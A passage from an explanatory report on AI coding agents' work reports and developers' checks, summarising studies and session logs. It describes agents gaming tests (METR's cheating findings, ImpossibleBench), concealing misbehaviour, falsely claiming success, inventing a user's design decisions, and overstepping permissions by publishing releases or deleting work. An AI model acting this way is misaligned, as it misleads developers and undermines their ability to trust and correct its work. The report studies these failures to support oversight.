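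Language models wrote the requests in the chains by working backwards from the developers' tests. Other models audited the requests, but no person has yet reviewed them, so some failures may come from unclear requests. The chains are also limited because many of the projects are small and not every request depends on the one before it.

### When an agent breaks the rules of a test

A benchmark score also depends on how evaluators treat passes that an agent achieves by forbidden means. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other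 public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to get a better result.

| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It leaves the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
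| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The agent's behavior is the same in all three rows, yet the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The first row is the most relevant to somebody who wants to rely on the agent's work, since a solution that breaks the rules of the task is not what they asked for. It may understate what the model could do within the rules, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly. Leaving out the attempts with cheating avoids that problem but removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. The estimate of 270 hours is far beyond the range the tasks can measure, and METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

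OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. Based on its own observations and incidents that OpenAI disclosed, METR also reports that the model tended to conceal misbehavior as well as cheat.

### Comparing agents' reports with the results

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied what agents claimed at the end of a task. Advani calls a run a false success if the agent says it has completed the task but the state of the system shows otherwise. The study covers 9,876 customer-service runs on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and 1,879 runs on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. Advani sorted the failed customer-service runs into false successes, honest failures and ambiguous cases, and these labels matched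 human annotators' labels 91.5% of the time.

False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system, so the lower share may be because the customer notices when a repair hasn't worked. On AppWorld, Advani reports a false-success rate of 75.8% for coding agents that assessed their own work and explicitly stated its status. This rate excludes agents that stopped without saying how the task had gone, so it doesn't describe coding agents in general.

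The share of failures that an agent reports as successes also differs from the share of its success reports that are false, which is what a developer needs to know. Suppose that an agent claims success in 45% of its failures and reports all its real successes correctly. If it succeeds at 60% of tasks, then 18% of its runs are false successes, and 23% of its claims of success are false. If it succeeds at 95% of tasks, only 2.3% of those claims are false. Its claims of success are therefore false ten times as often in the first case, even though it misreports the same share of its failures in both.

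Advani also tried to detect false successes automatically. Each detector was scored on the chance that it ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random run of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5. Five language models acting as judges, each prompted in five ways, never scored above 0.65 on the customer-service tasks, and judges reached only 0.54 on AppWorld. They tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success. Simple statistical detectors based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on the customer-service tasks and 0.95 on AppWorld, but Advani recommends adapting them to each kind of work and using them to choose which runs to inspect.

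*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) checked reports in a more demanding setting, where coding agents had to build, extend or improve other agents. One task called for an agent that translates scientific PDFs. In the building tasks, the coding agent saw a written requirement and two example cases, and the researchers tested the finished product on six further cases. In 50 attempts to build a new agent, the average score was 11.2 out of 100, and 20 attempts scored zero.

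*AgentSWE* compared coding agents' final reports with the records of their work. The agents' own records contradicted claims of completion in 6 of 42 reports on building a new agent and 3 of 19 on improving an existing one, or about 15% overall. Yang and colleagues found a higher share of work reports with unfaithful claims in real sessions, but they counted false claims of any kind, whereas *AgentSWE* counted only false claims of completion. The records contradicted none of the *AgentSWE* reports that admitted partial failure. The sample is small, but it suggests that a developer can believe an admission of failure more readily than a claim of success.

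Some of the agents that the coding agents modified also misreported their results. In 33 attempts to add features to an existing agent, the coding agent delivered a modified version that the researchers could test. In 13 of those cases, the modified agent reported outcomes that its own logs or data contradicted. A developer who has a coding agent modify another agent may therefore receive false reports from both.

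A report can agree with the records and still give a misleading impression of the work. In 11 of the 50 attempts to build a new agent, the product scored at least 90 on the example cases at the end of development, but these products averaged 9.9 on the further cases. A builder that reported its final development score would have been badly wrong about how the product would perform, even though the score was accurate for its own tests. Wang, Qian and colleagues would not have counted that report as contradicted, because the poor results came from the further cases, which the builder never saw.

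The statement "all tests pass" can mislead in a similar way. *ImpossibleBench*, a paper submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference, changes the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written request. Agents are told to follow the request, which means failing the tests, so any pass counts as a violation. In one version of the SWE-bench tasks, where a single test expects a wrong result, the five models with published headline figures passed between 39% and 76% of the time, with GPT-5 the highest. In another version, which adds a test that contradicts an existing one, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time. On shorter programming problems with a single wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9% of the time.

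The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the short problems. With a prompt to pass all the tests, GPT-5 violated the request in 92% of the problems with contradictory tests. A prompt to stop and explain any faulty test reduced the rate to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks, however, stricter instructions reduced its rate only from 66% to 54%.

These rates describe how 2025 models behaved when no honest solution could pass, which is rare in ordinary work. In a 2025 review, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its logs of 498 unmodified SWE-bench Verified tasks for patches that passed the tests but clearly didn't solve the problem. It found five by OpenAI's o4-mini and none by the other four models, including GPT-5. The search tool can miss cases, and CAISI looked only for patches written to fit the tests, so the count excludes honest mistakes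 that happened to pass. SWE-bench also hides the tests that decide whether a patch passes, while *ImpossibleBench* lets the agent read and edit them. Developers' own projects usually give agents that access, so the rate there could be higher than CAISI found even when the tests are sound.

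## Records of real coding sessions

Session logs from real projects record things that benchmarks leave out, such as developers changing a request halfway through, objecting to results or giving up. Researchers can also use them to compare an agent's claims with the evidence it had when it made them. Logs are less useful than benchmarks for judging whether the work succeeded, because no hidden tests run at the end and many sessions stop before the developer has tried the result.

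### Who contributed the logs

Most session logs stay private, but two large public collections contain logs that developers chose to publish. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects logs from users of Entire, a tool that saves each session alongside a project's code and links it to the resulting commits (saved sets of changes). By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public projects, including 229,000 developer messages and 2 million tool calls. The earliest sessions date from the start of 2026. About 69% of all sessions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and most of the rest come from agents such as Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI.

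The other collection comes from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with an agent as text files in the project's folder. Tang and colleagues found 14,789 of these sessions, dating from September 2024 to April 2026, in 1,441 public projects. Most took place in a code editor such as Cursor, although more than half of the files don't name the agent. Tang and colleagues combined these sessions with 5,785 SWE-chat sessions from January to April 2026, in which developers ran agents from the command line.

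The contributors aren't typical developers, because they adopted a new tool early and agreed to let strangers read their conversations. Companies' private code is missing, and about 16% of the SWE-chat sessions come from the project that develops Entire.

SWE-chat also misses sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent had done, because those logs never reach the public project. A language model rated the success of each recorded session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. The real share of abandoned sessions is unknown, but Baumann and colleagues calculated that if it were 20% and each of those sessions scored zero, the average across all sessions would be 58.6.

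### What developers kept and what they objected to

Baumann and colleagues replayed the agents' edits and traced each line an agent wrote to the final commit. Of the lines agents wrote, 59.4% survived, developers left out 29.8%, and agents overwrote most of the rest. The researchers also checked 100 deletions by hand to see whether the code had moved elsewhere. In 92 cases, it did not reappear in the commit in any form.

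The survival figure was only 44.3% in the first release of the data, in April 2026. Better agents may explain part of the rise since then, but the collection also grew from 205 projects to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The two figures come from different groups of developers using different mixes of agents. The survival figures and the comparisons below depend on linking sessions to commits. For the survival analysis, the researchers could do this unambiguously in only 47.7% of sessions.

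Whether developers keep an agent's code is a poor guide to whether the code is correct. A developer may discard code that was only an experiment, or keep a faulty line because nobody looked at it. In 41.1% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they wrote some of the code themselves. But an automatic scanner found that vibe coding introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 where developers and the agent both wrote code and 0.12 where people wrote everything. The projects and tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agent. One possible reason developers kept more of the vibe-coded lines, despite the higher rate of detected weaknesses, is that they examined the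 code less.

Objections bear more directly on what agents claim. In Claude Code sessions, developers pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% with interruptions included. They redirected the agent with a correction, rejected what it had done, or reported that the result didn't work. In one case, an agent announced a successful fix and the developer replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. But a correction may only refine a request that the agent had carried out as written. The 50.2% therefore measures friction, and the share of false claims could be much lower.

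Pushback also depends on what a developer can see. It was most frequent, at 74%, in two groups of requests, one of which concerned the visible parts of an application. Developers can spot a misplaced button as soon as the page loads, but they may not notice for weeks that a payment routine fails only when the connection drops.

### Episodes in which a developer complained

Tang and colleagues looked more closely at what had gone wrong when developers objected. They had a language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and record every episode in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. Each record had to quote the conversation and show the developer's objection. The model produced 29,896 records, then rejected almost half as unsupported in a second pass, leaving 16,118. The most common fault was listing something as not done when the agent might have done it outside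 the log.

Two researchers then read 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% genuine. In a separate check of 30 sessions, reviewers gave the method an average of 1.77 out of 2 for finding all the episodes. The categories are less certain, since the model's label for the form an episode took matched the researchers' agreed answer 84% of the time.

The agent misreported the state of its own work in 22.58% of the episodes (about 3,640). Only violations of a developer's explicit instructions (38.33%) and misreadings of what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. An episode could fall into more than one category. In one session, a developer asked the agent to verify, item by item, that a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an address, and the program failed because the database lacked a required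 column.

The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents give false reports. The share can rise even when agents misreport less often. For example, if developers complain ten times per 100 messages and two of those complaints concern misreporting, the share is 20%. If better coding then halves the total to five, and complaints about misreporting fall only to 1.5, the share rises to 30%.

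Tang and colleagues found that episodes became less frequent per developer message between February 2025 and April 2026, while misreporting made up a growing share of them. Both trends could also come from a change in the data. Later months contain more command-line sessions, which had fewer episodes per message than editor sessions (0.051 compared with 0.132) but a higher share of misreporting (26.66% compared with 20.36%). Within each type of session, the share of misreporting still rose, but neither rise was statistically significant. The logs are therefore weak evidence that agents' reports got worse, and they don't show that the number of false reports increased.

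Very few of the episodes did damage that was hard to undo. Tang and colleagues counted 11. Five affected systems outside the project, and four affected the project's shared state, such as its history or releases. Most of the 11 involved an agent that went beyond what it had permission to do. One agent published a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer had not saved. In a third case, a developer wanted to let users log in without a password. According to the developer, the agent's changes destroyed the existing user accounts, and its next changes would have deleted them again.

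The count of 11 is imprecise because the model was least accurate at labelling severity. When the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat the analysis on 500 sessions, they reported only that hard-to-reverse cases stayed below 2%. A rate just under 2% would mean about 320 such episodes in the full collection. Such damage was evidently rare in these logs, but it is unclear from them whether it occurs in one episode in 1,500 or one in 100.

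Agents seldom corrected themselves unprompted in these records. Only 1,504 episodes had an outcome visible in the conversation. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it did so unprompted. However, an episode entered the data only if a developer had complained, so the figures leave out most errors that agents caught early.

A session was also more likely to have at least one episode if the previous session in the same project had one (51.9%, compared with 33.6% if it had none). This could be because of a faulty change left in the code, a difficult project or a demanding developer.

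### How many work reports contain an unfaithful claim

Developers can complain only about the false claims they notice. To find the others, Yang and colleagues randomly selected 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one complete work report from each where possible, which gave them 435 reports. One researcher checked the claims in each report against the conversation and tool results before it, and a second verified the judgments. They did not judge a claim unfaithful solely because a test was missing.

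The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%), with a margin of sampling error of about 4.5 percentage points either way. They could not settle some claims from the log but kept those reports in the total, so the true share may be higher.

Of the 162 reports, 100 contained more than one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. A developer who finds one unfaithful claim in a report therefore has good reason to check the rest.

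Some unfaithful claims concern work that succeeded, unlike the false successes that Advani measured in benchmarks. In one session, an agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. The developer noticed the odd total, and the agent corrected it in the project's records.

Yang and colleagues used a different set of cases to study what kinds of false claims agents make. They started from 1,221 of the episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as misreporting, and kept those in which the agent admitted or corrected the claim after a developer challenged it. They could classify 339 claims, some of which belonged to more than one type.

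| Type of unfaithful claim | Share of the 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", although two controls on the page still used the old text boxes |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 pending items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | One audio component named as the cause of silence, with nothing to single it out |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A change to the settings page, reported as a change to the card the developer had asked about |

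Some of the overstated claims of success accompanied real edits and passing checks. In 56 of the claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent tested a plugin on its own, with a stand-in for the program that would normally load it. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that it should now start normally. When the developer tried it in the real program, it hung.

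The shares in the table probably exaggerate the dominance of overstated success, because this set includes only claims that a developer noticed. A developer who is told that a feature works will soon find out if it doesn't, but may never have a reason to question a wrong explanation of a past failure.

### Two reports with real evidence behind them

In one session, a developer wanted an agent to update an open pull request that conflicted with newer code. The pull request followed a branch (a separate line of work) in a contributor's fork, a personal copy of the project. The agent merged the code and passed 225 tests, but it pushed the result to the wrong repository, creating a branch under a different name in the main project, and reported "Done".

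The developer saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and asked why. The agent examined the branches and pushed again, this time under the expected name, but still to the main project. The pull request did not change. The agent discovered that the branch belonged to the fork only after this second failure. It then pushed the work there and confirmed that the pull request contained the right commit and could merge cleanly.

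The 225 tests showed that the merged code worked, and the successful push showed that the code had left the developer's machine, but neither showed whether the pull request contained that code. More tests would not have helped, and any automatic checks attached to the pull request would have examined the old code. The agent eventually found out by checking which commit the pull request contained, which it could have done before writing its report.

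A deployment can go wrong in the same way. One agent reported production "deployed and healthy" while an older version was still running. The healthy result included the commit it referred to, so the agent could have avoided the false claim by comparing that commit with the one it had just pushed.

A health check of this kind usually tests whether a service is running and answering requests. The old version was doing both, so the check would have passed even if the agent had fixed nothing. Yang and colleagues recommend that reviewers check whether any such result came from the version and the place named in the report. For a deployment, that means reading the version from the live system and, if the change was a bug fix, also trying the thing that was broken.

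### What a false report costs to put right

Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases from the report of the problem to the last work on it. On average, the developer needed 4.29 further turns, and the agent made about 35 tool calls. The agent's responses and commands took a median of 5.57 minutes, but a few long cases raised the average to 12.71 minutes. In one case in ten, they took more than 32 minutes.

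These times leave out the developer's own work because the researchers excluded the gaps between an agent's message and the developer's reply, when the developer might have been reading code, restarting a server or doing something unrelated. They also could not count any time the developer lost before noticing the problem. Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, though some of it was surely with the broken software and not with the report.

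The figures give a rough idea of how much time is worth spending on checks in ordinary sessions. If 37.24% of reports contain an unfaithful claim, each such report wastes 12.71 minutes, and a check catches 90% of them, then checking saves an average of 0.3724 × 0.9 × 12.71 = 4.3 minutes per report. Under these assumptions, a two-minute check is worthwhile but a 15-minute one is not.

However, the 12.71 minutes covers only time lost to false claims that someone caught during a recorded conversation. It excludes harm such as a customer being charged twice or a fault that surfaces a month later. Claims with those consequences are rare but may account for most of the total loss. A team would do better to spend its 15-minute checks on reports about payments or deployments than to spread them evenly across all reports.

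### Checking claims automatically

Somebody who has the session log can have another model do part of the checking. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a tool that uses GPT-6 Astra. It receives a work report and the log up to that point, picks out the claims that can be checked against the log, checks each one and returns a judgment with the evidence for it. Its instructions draw on the types of false claim found earlier, so the model looks, for example, for a check that covered less than the report suggests. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

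The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly chosen reports. Of the claims FaithDetector flagged, 90.93% were unfaithful (its precision). It flagged 86.98% of the unfaithful claims (its recall) and left 97.76% of the faithful claims unflagged.

These three percentages determine the share of claims that were unfaithful. If that share is u, the detector correctly flags 0.8698 × u of all claims and wrongly flags 0.0224 × (1 − u). Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and it equals 0.9093 only if u is about 0.205. The table's counts for 1,000 claims are calculated from this share and the published percentages.

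| Method | Unfaithful claims | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 205 | 178 | 27 | 18 |
| Same model, simple question | 205 | 122 | 83 | 33 |

FaithDetector would flag 196 of the 1,000 claims and pass 804. Of those it passed, 27 (about 3%) would be unfaithful, compared with about 20% of all claims. That is a large improvement for routine work, but the error rate is still far too high for a developer to skip a 15-minute check of a report whose failure would waste 280 hours. Skipping that check would require an error rate of about one in a thousand.

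The counts also depend on how often agents make unfaithful claims. If only 5% of an agent's claims were unfaithful, the same detector would catch 43 of the 50 unfaithful claims in every 1,000 and raise 21 false alarms, so a third of its warnings would be mistaken. Developers may start to ignore a tool that is wrong that often.

Both methods had to distinguish real errors from small differences in wording. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this error, but the simpler method missed it. In another report, an agent said the package install command had created a particular file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterward, but the researchers accepted it because the command normally creates that file.

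The results come from one test by the tool's developers. They warn that their annotations may contain the same errors as the detector's output, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is. The test also excluded claims that couldn't be checked against the log. If an agent uses the wrong database and never records its address, no one can find the mistake by reading the log, so a detector like this can supplement a check of the live system but can't replace it.

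### Why the published rates differ

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research organization Transluce, reports severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, a much lower figure than the others. An agent oversells its work if a user who read only its messages would think things were better, more complete or better tested than the agent's own evidence showed. A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged the sessions, and a second model argued against each severe verdict to remove mistakes.

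Overselling counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. One agent was supposed to interview a user about the design of a feature and record the answers for later agents to follow. Its tool for asking questions was broken, and all 16 questions came back unanswered. The agent invented a decision for each one and saved them as the user's choices. The user discovered this and asked where the answers had come from. Otherwise, every later agent would have built on the invented decisions.

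The 1.8%, the 22.58% and the 37.24% are shares of different things.

| Study | What it counts | What qualifies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Work reports | At least one claim that the log contradicts or doesn't support | 37.24% of 435 |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes in which a developer objected | The agent had misreported its own work | 22.58% of 16,118 |
| Transluce | Sessions | Overselling that was flagrant or had serious consequences | 1.8% of 4,788 |

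The miscount of to-do files shows how one report can be consistent with all three results. The total of 14 was wrong, so the report contains an unfaithful claim. It is also an episode of misreporting, because the developer questioned the number. But it would not count as severe overselling, because it was an honest mistake with no serious consequences. If the developer had not noticed the error, only checking the report against the log would have revealed it.

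The studies also suggest that many false claims go unchallenged. Developers objected to about 3,640 episodes of misreporting across 20,574 sessions, or at most 18% of sessions even if each episode occurred in a different one. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in twice that share of their sample, although they read only one report per session. Stricter standards may account for some of the gap, as may the SpecStory sessions, which Yang and colleagues did not use. But it is hard to explain all of it unless developers often miss false claims or quietly fix the problem without commenting.

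The three results aren't independent, because they all rely on SWE-chat. Yang and colleagues also drew their types of false claim from episodes that Tang and colleagues had selected with a language model. If that model tended to miss a certain kind of misreporting, both studies would understate it. The 37.24% figure is less affected because it comes from a random sample that people annotated, but it still describes the same volunteers and mostly the same agent.

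Transluce also examined one set of sessions from outside the public collections, 3,627 from its own staff's work. Severe overselling appeared in 0.1% of them, or about four sessions, roughly one-eighteenth of the rate in SWE-chat. The two groups used different models for different tasks, so the comparison can't show which agents or habits produce honest reports. But the difference is large enough that a team shouldn't assume that any published rate applies to its own work. It can instead sample a few hundred of its own agents' reports and check them against the logs, as Yang and colleagues did.

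## Experiments and surveys on how developers check agents

The session logs suggest that developers let many false claims pass, but a log can look the same whether a developer missed an error or noticed it and fixed it without saying so. In an experiment, researchers can count how many errors a person caught, because they planted the errors or examined every finished program themselves. Surveys reach more developers and cover habits that logs don't record, but the answers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

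### Insecure code and misplaced confidence

Several early experiments tested security. Insecure code often works normally in ordinary use, so a developer who only runs the program sees nothing wrong. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours to complete a set of short programming tasks. Thirty-three, chosen at random, could use an assistant that ran on Codex, an early OpenAI language model (not the company's later agent of the same name). The other 14 had no assistant, and everyone could search the web. The researchers examined each answer for security flaws.

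| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

In the database task, 36% of the people with the assistant and 7% of those without it wrote code that was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a database command into an ordinary form field. Yet on every task, the people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the others rated theirs. One of them asked for code to sign a message, worked out that a line was missing, wrote some tests and submitted the code once it passed. The tests checked that the signing worked, but the code was insecure.

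The evidence that the assistant made the code worse is weaker than these percentages suggest, because each person in the smaller group accounts for seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues controlled for people's experience and security training, the overall effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). None of the five tasks showed a significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

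Later experiments have mostly not found that assistants make code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build a small web application with user accounts. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini and one used the paid version. Code security did not differ significantly between the groups, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium effect, so they could have missed a small one.

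Overconfidence has been more persistent, though the assistant may not be its cause. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to complete two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, but none of the programs was fully secure. Developers acknowledged this after only eight of the 44 tasks without Copilot and three of the 44 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

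Copilot made the programs more likely to work. On the harder task, which involved access to a user's Gmail account, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it. All of these working programs had security flaws, so Copilot doubled the number of insecure programs that worked well enough to deploy.

Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One asked it to review the code, received several recommendations and finished the task without applying them. The researchers later added a request for a security review to 38 of the saved conversations. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases where the code could use an outdated security protocol, but only 42% of cases where the program failed to check that it had reached the right server. Developers can therefore get useful help by asking a specific question, but they have to think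 to ask it and then act on the answer.

### Believed and measured speed

Developers can also misjudge how much an assistant helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

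These developers mostly used models from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to current agents. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

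METR considers even these estimates unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to record their time. METR believes the real speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but says the data are only very weak evidence of its size.

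The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. If others did the same, the 19% figure applies only to tasks they were willing to do with or without AI. Withheld tasks are a weaker explanation for the gap between belief and measurement, because the developers gave their estimates after finishing the study.

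Neither trial measured how often the AI was wrong or how many of its errors the developers caught. A developer who takes longer might be correcting poor code, checking good code thoroughly or waiting for a response. In the second trial, some developers said that the quality of their finished work, including its tests and documentation, depended on whether they had used AI. The results suggest that a team shouldn't decide how much checking an agent needs by asking developers how much time it saves them.

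### Faults planted in an agent's work

To test directly how well developers check an agent's work, researchers need faults that they know about and the developers don't. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six small Python tasks each and an agent to do the programming. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent fault, meaning that it broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case but still passed the checks. Participants had to pass the checks before handing over their work, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

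The participants readily noticed the faults that made the checks fail, but they corrected only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they left a fault in as when they corrected it (4.12 compared with 4.30 in the first half of the session).

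If developers at work did no better, checking would be worth much less than in the earlier example, where 2% of reports were false and a 15-minute check caught 90% of the false ones. At a detection rate of 39%, about 1.2% of accepted reports would still be false, and the check would be worthwhile only if a false report caused a loss of more than about 32 hours, up from 14 in that example.

More skilled programmers corrected more of the silent faults. Beginners corrected 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. They presumably spent some of the extra time making the correction, so the figures don't show that five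 more minutes of reading would have revealed the other faults.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. The ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 when participants had corrected the fault and 3.49 when they had not. Of the sixteen people who corrected one silent fault and missed the other, ten rated their checking higher on the task they got right. A team lead may therefore learn more by asking a reviewer "How closely did you check this?" than by asking "Are you sure it works?", at least when comparing two reviews by the same person.

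Feedback may also help. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants corrected 28% of silent faults in the first half and 51% in the second, though practice could explain some of the improvement.

Any extra alertness may not last long. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are very small, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but a larger study is needed to confirm it. If it is real, it matters most for users of good agents, who see long runs of correct work between failures.

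The 39% detection rate is specific to the study's conditions. The participants were working on unfamiliar code, and nobody would suffer if it failed. A developer who knows the payment system and has to answer customers' complaints might check more carefully. But a third of the tasks contained silent faults, and a developer who encountered one in every 50 changes would have less reason to stay alert. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists controlled studies of automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automatic system, among the research that reviewers of AI-written code need.

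### Labels, records and automatic comments

One simple idea is to label AI-written code so that reviewers treat it with more suspicion. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-written and varied which passages they labelled between participants. Any difference in behavior therefore came from the label, not the code.

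Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but the length of the jumps between the points they looked at, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change. Twenty of the 32 said they had judged both kinds of code by the same criteria. The researchers had planted faults to make the reviews realistic but did not record who found them, so it is unknown whether the extra time improved the results.

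Reviewers can also read a record of the agent's actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. When shown a long display of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors with important effects. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The agent answered questions rather than writing software, so the result may not apply to developers who can run the code.

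Comments from another AI model can draw a reviewer's attention to less important problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. They found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they neither saved time nor became more confident. Explanations can also mislead people. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system's recommendations even when the explanations were wrong. An agent's work report is also an explanation, and a developer usually reads it before the code.

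### Reviewing code and approving actions

Experiments of this kind present participants with a fault and ask them to deliver working code, whereas developers at work decide for themselves what to check. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents about their habits (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

| Way of reviewing agent-written code | Share of respondents |
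|---|---|
| Compare the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspect the changed lines | 56% |
| Try to understand the approach behind the changes | 53% |
| Rely on automated tests or continuous integration | 38% |
| Ask another developer | 21% |
| Use another AI tool | 12% |

The three most common methods all depend on the developer's attention, but 140 of the 202 respondents who answered the question (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. About half found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Half also said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. And 41% often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

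The survey also covered actions an agent takes while it works, such as deleting files or changing a live database. Of the respondents, 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, but 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. This was most common for access to the internet and other connected services (36%) and least common for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

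Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about approving agents' actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Code review comes too late to stop a destructive command, which may also leave no trace in the finished code. Only 20% of the respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents had done.

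Developers who inspected the changed lines were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a list of changes gives people something concrete to check, and they recommend that agents show in advance which files or resources an action will affect. The benefit of such a preview is still a hypothesis, and it is worth testing before relying on it, because the interface that raised people's confidence did not make them more accurate.

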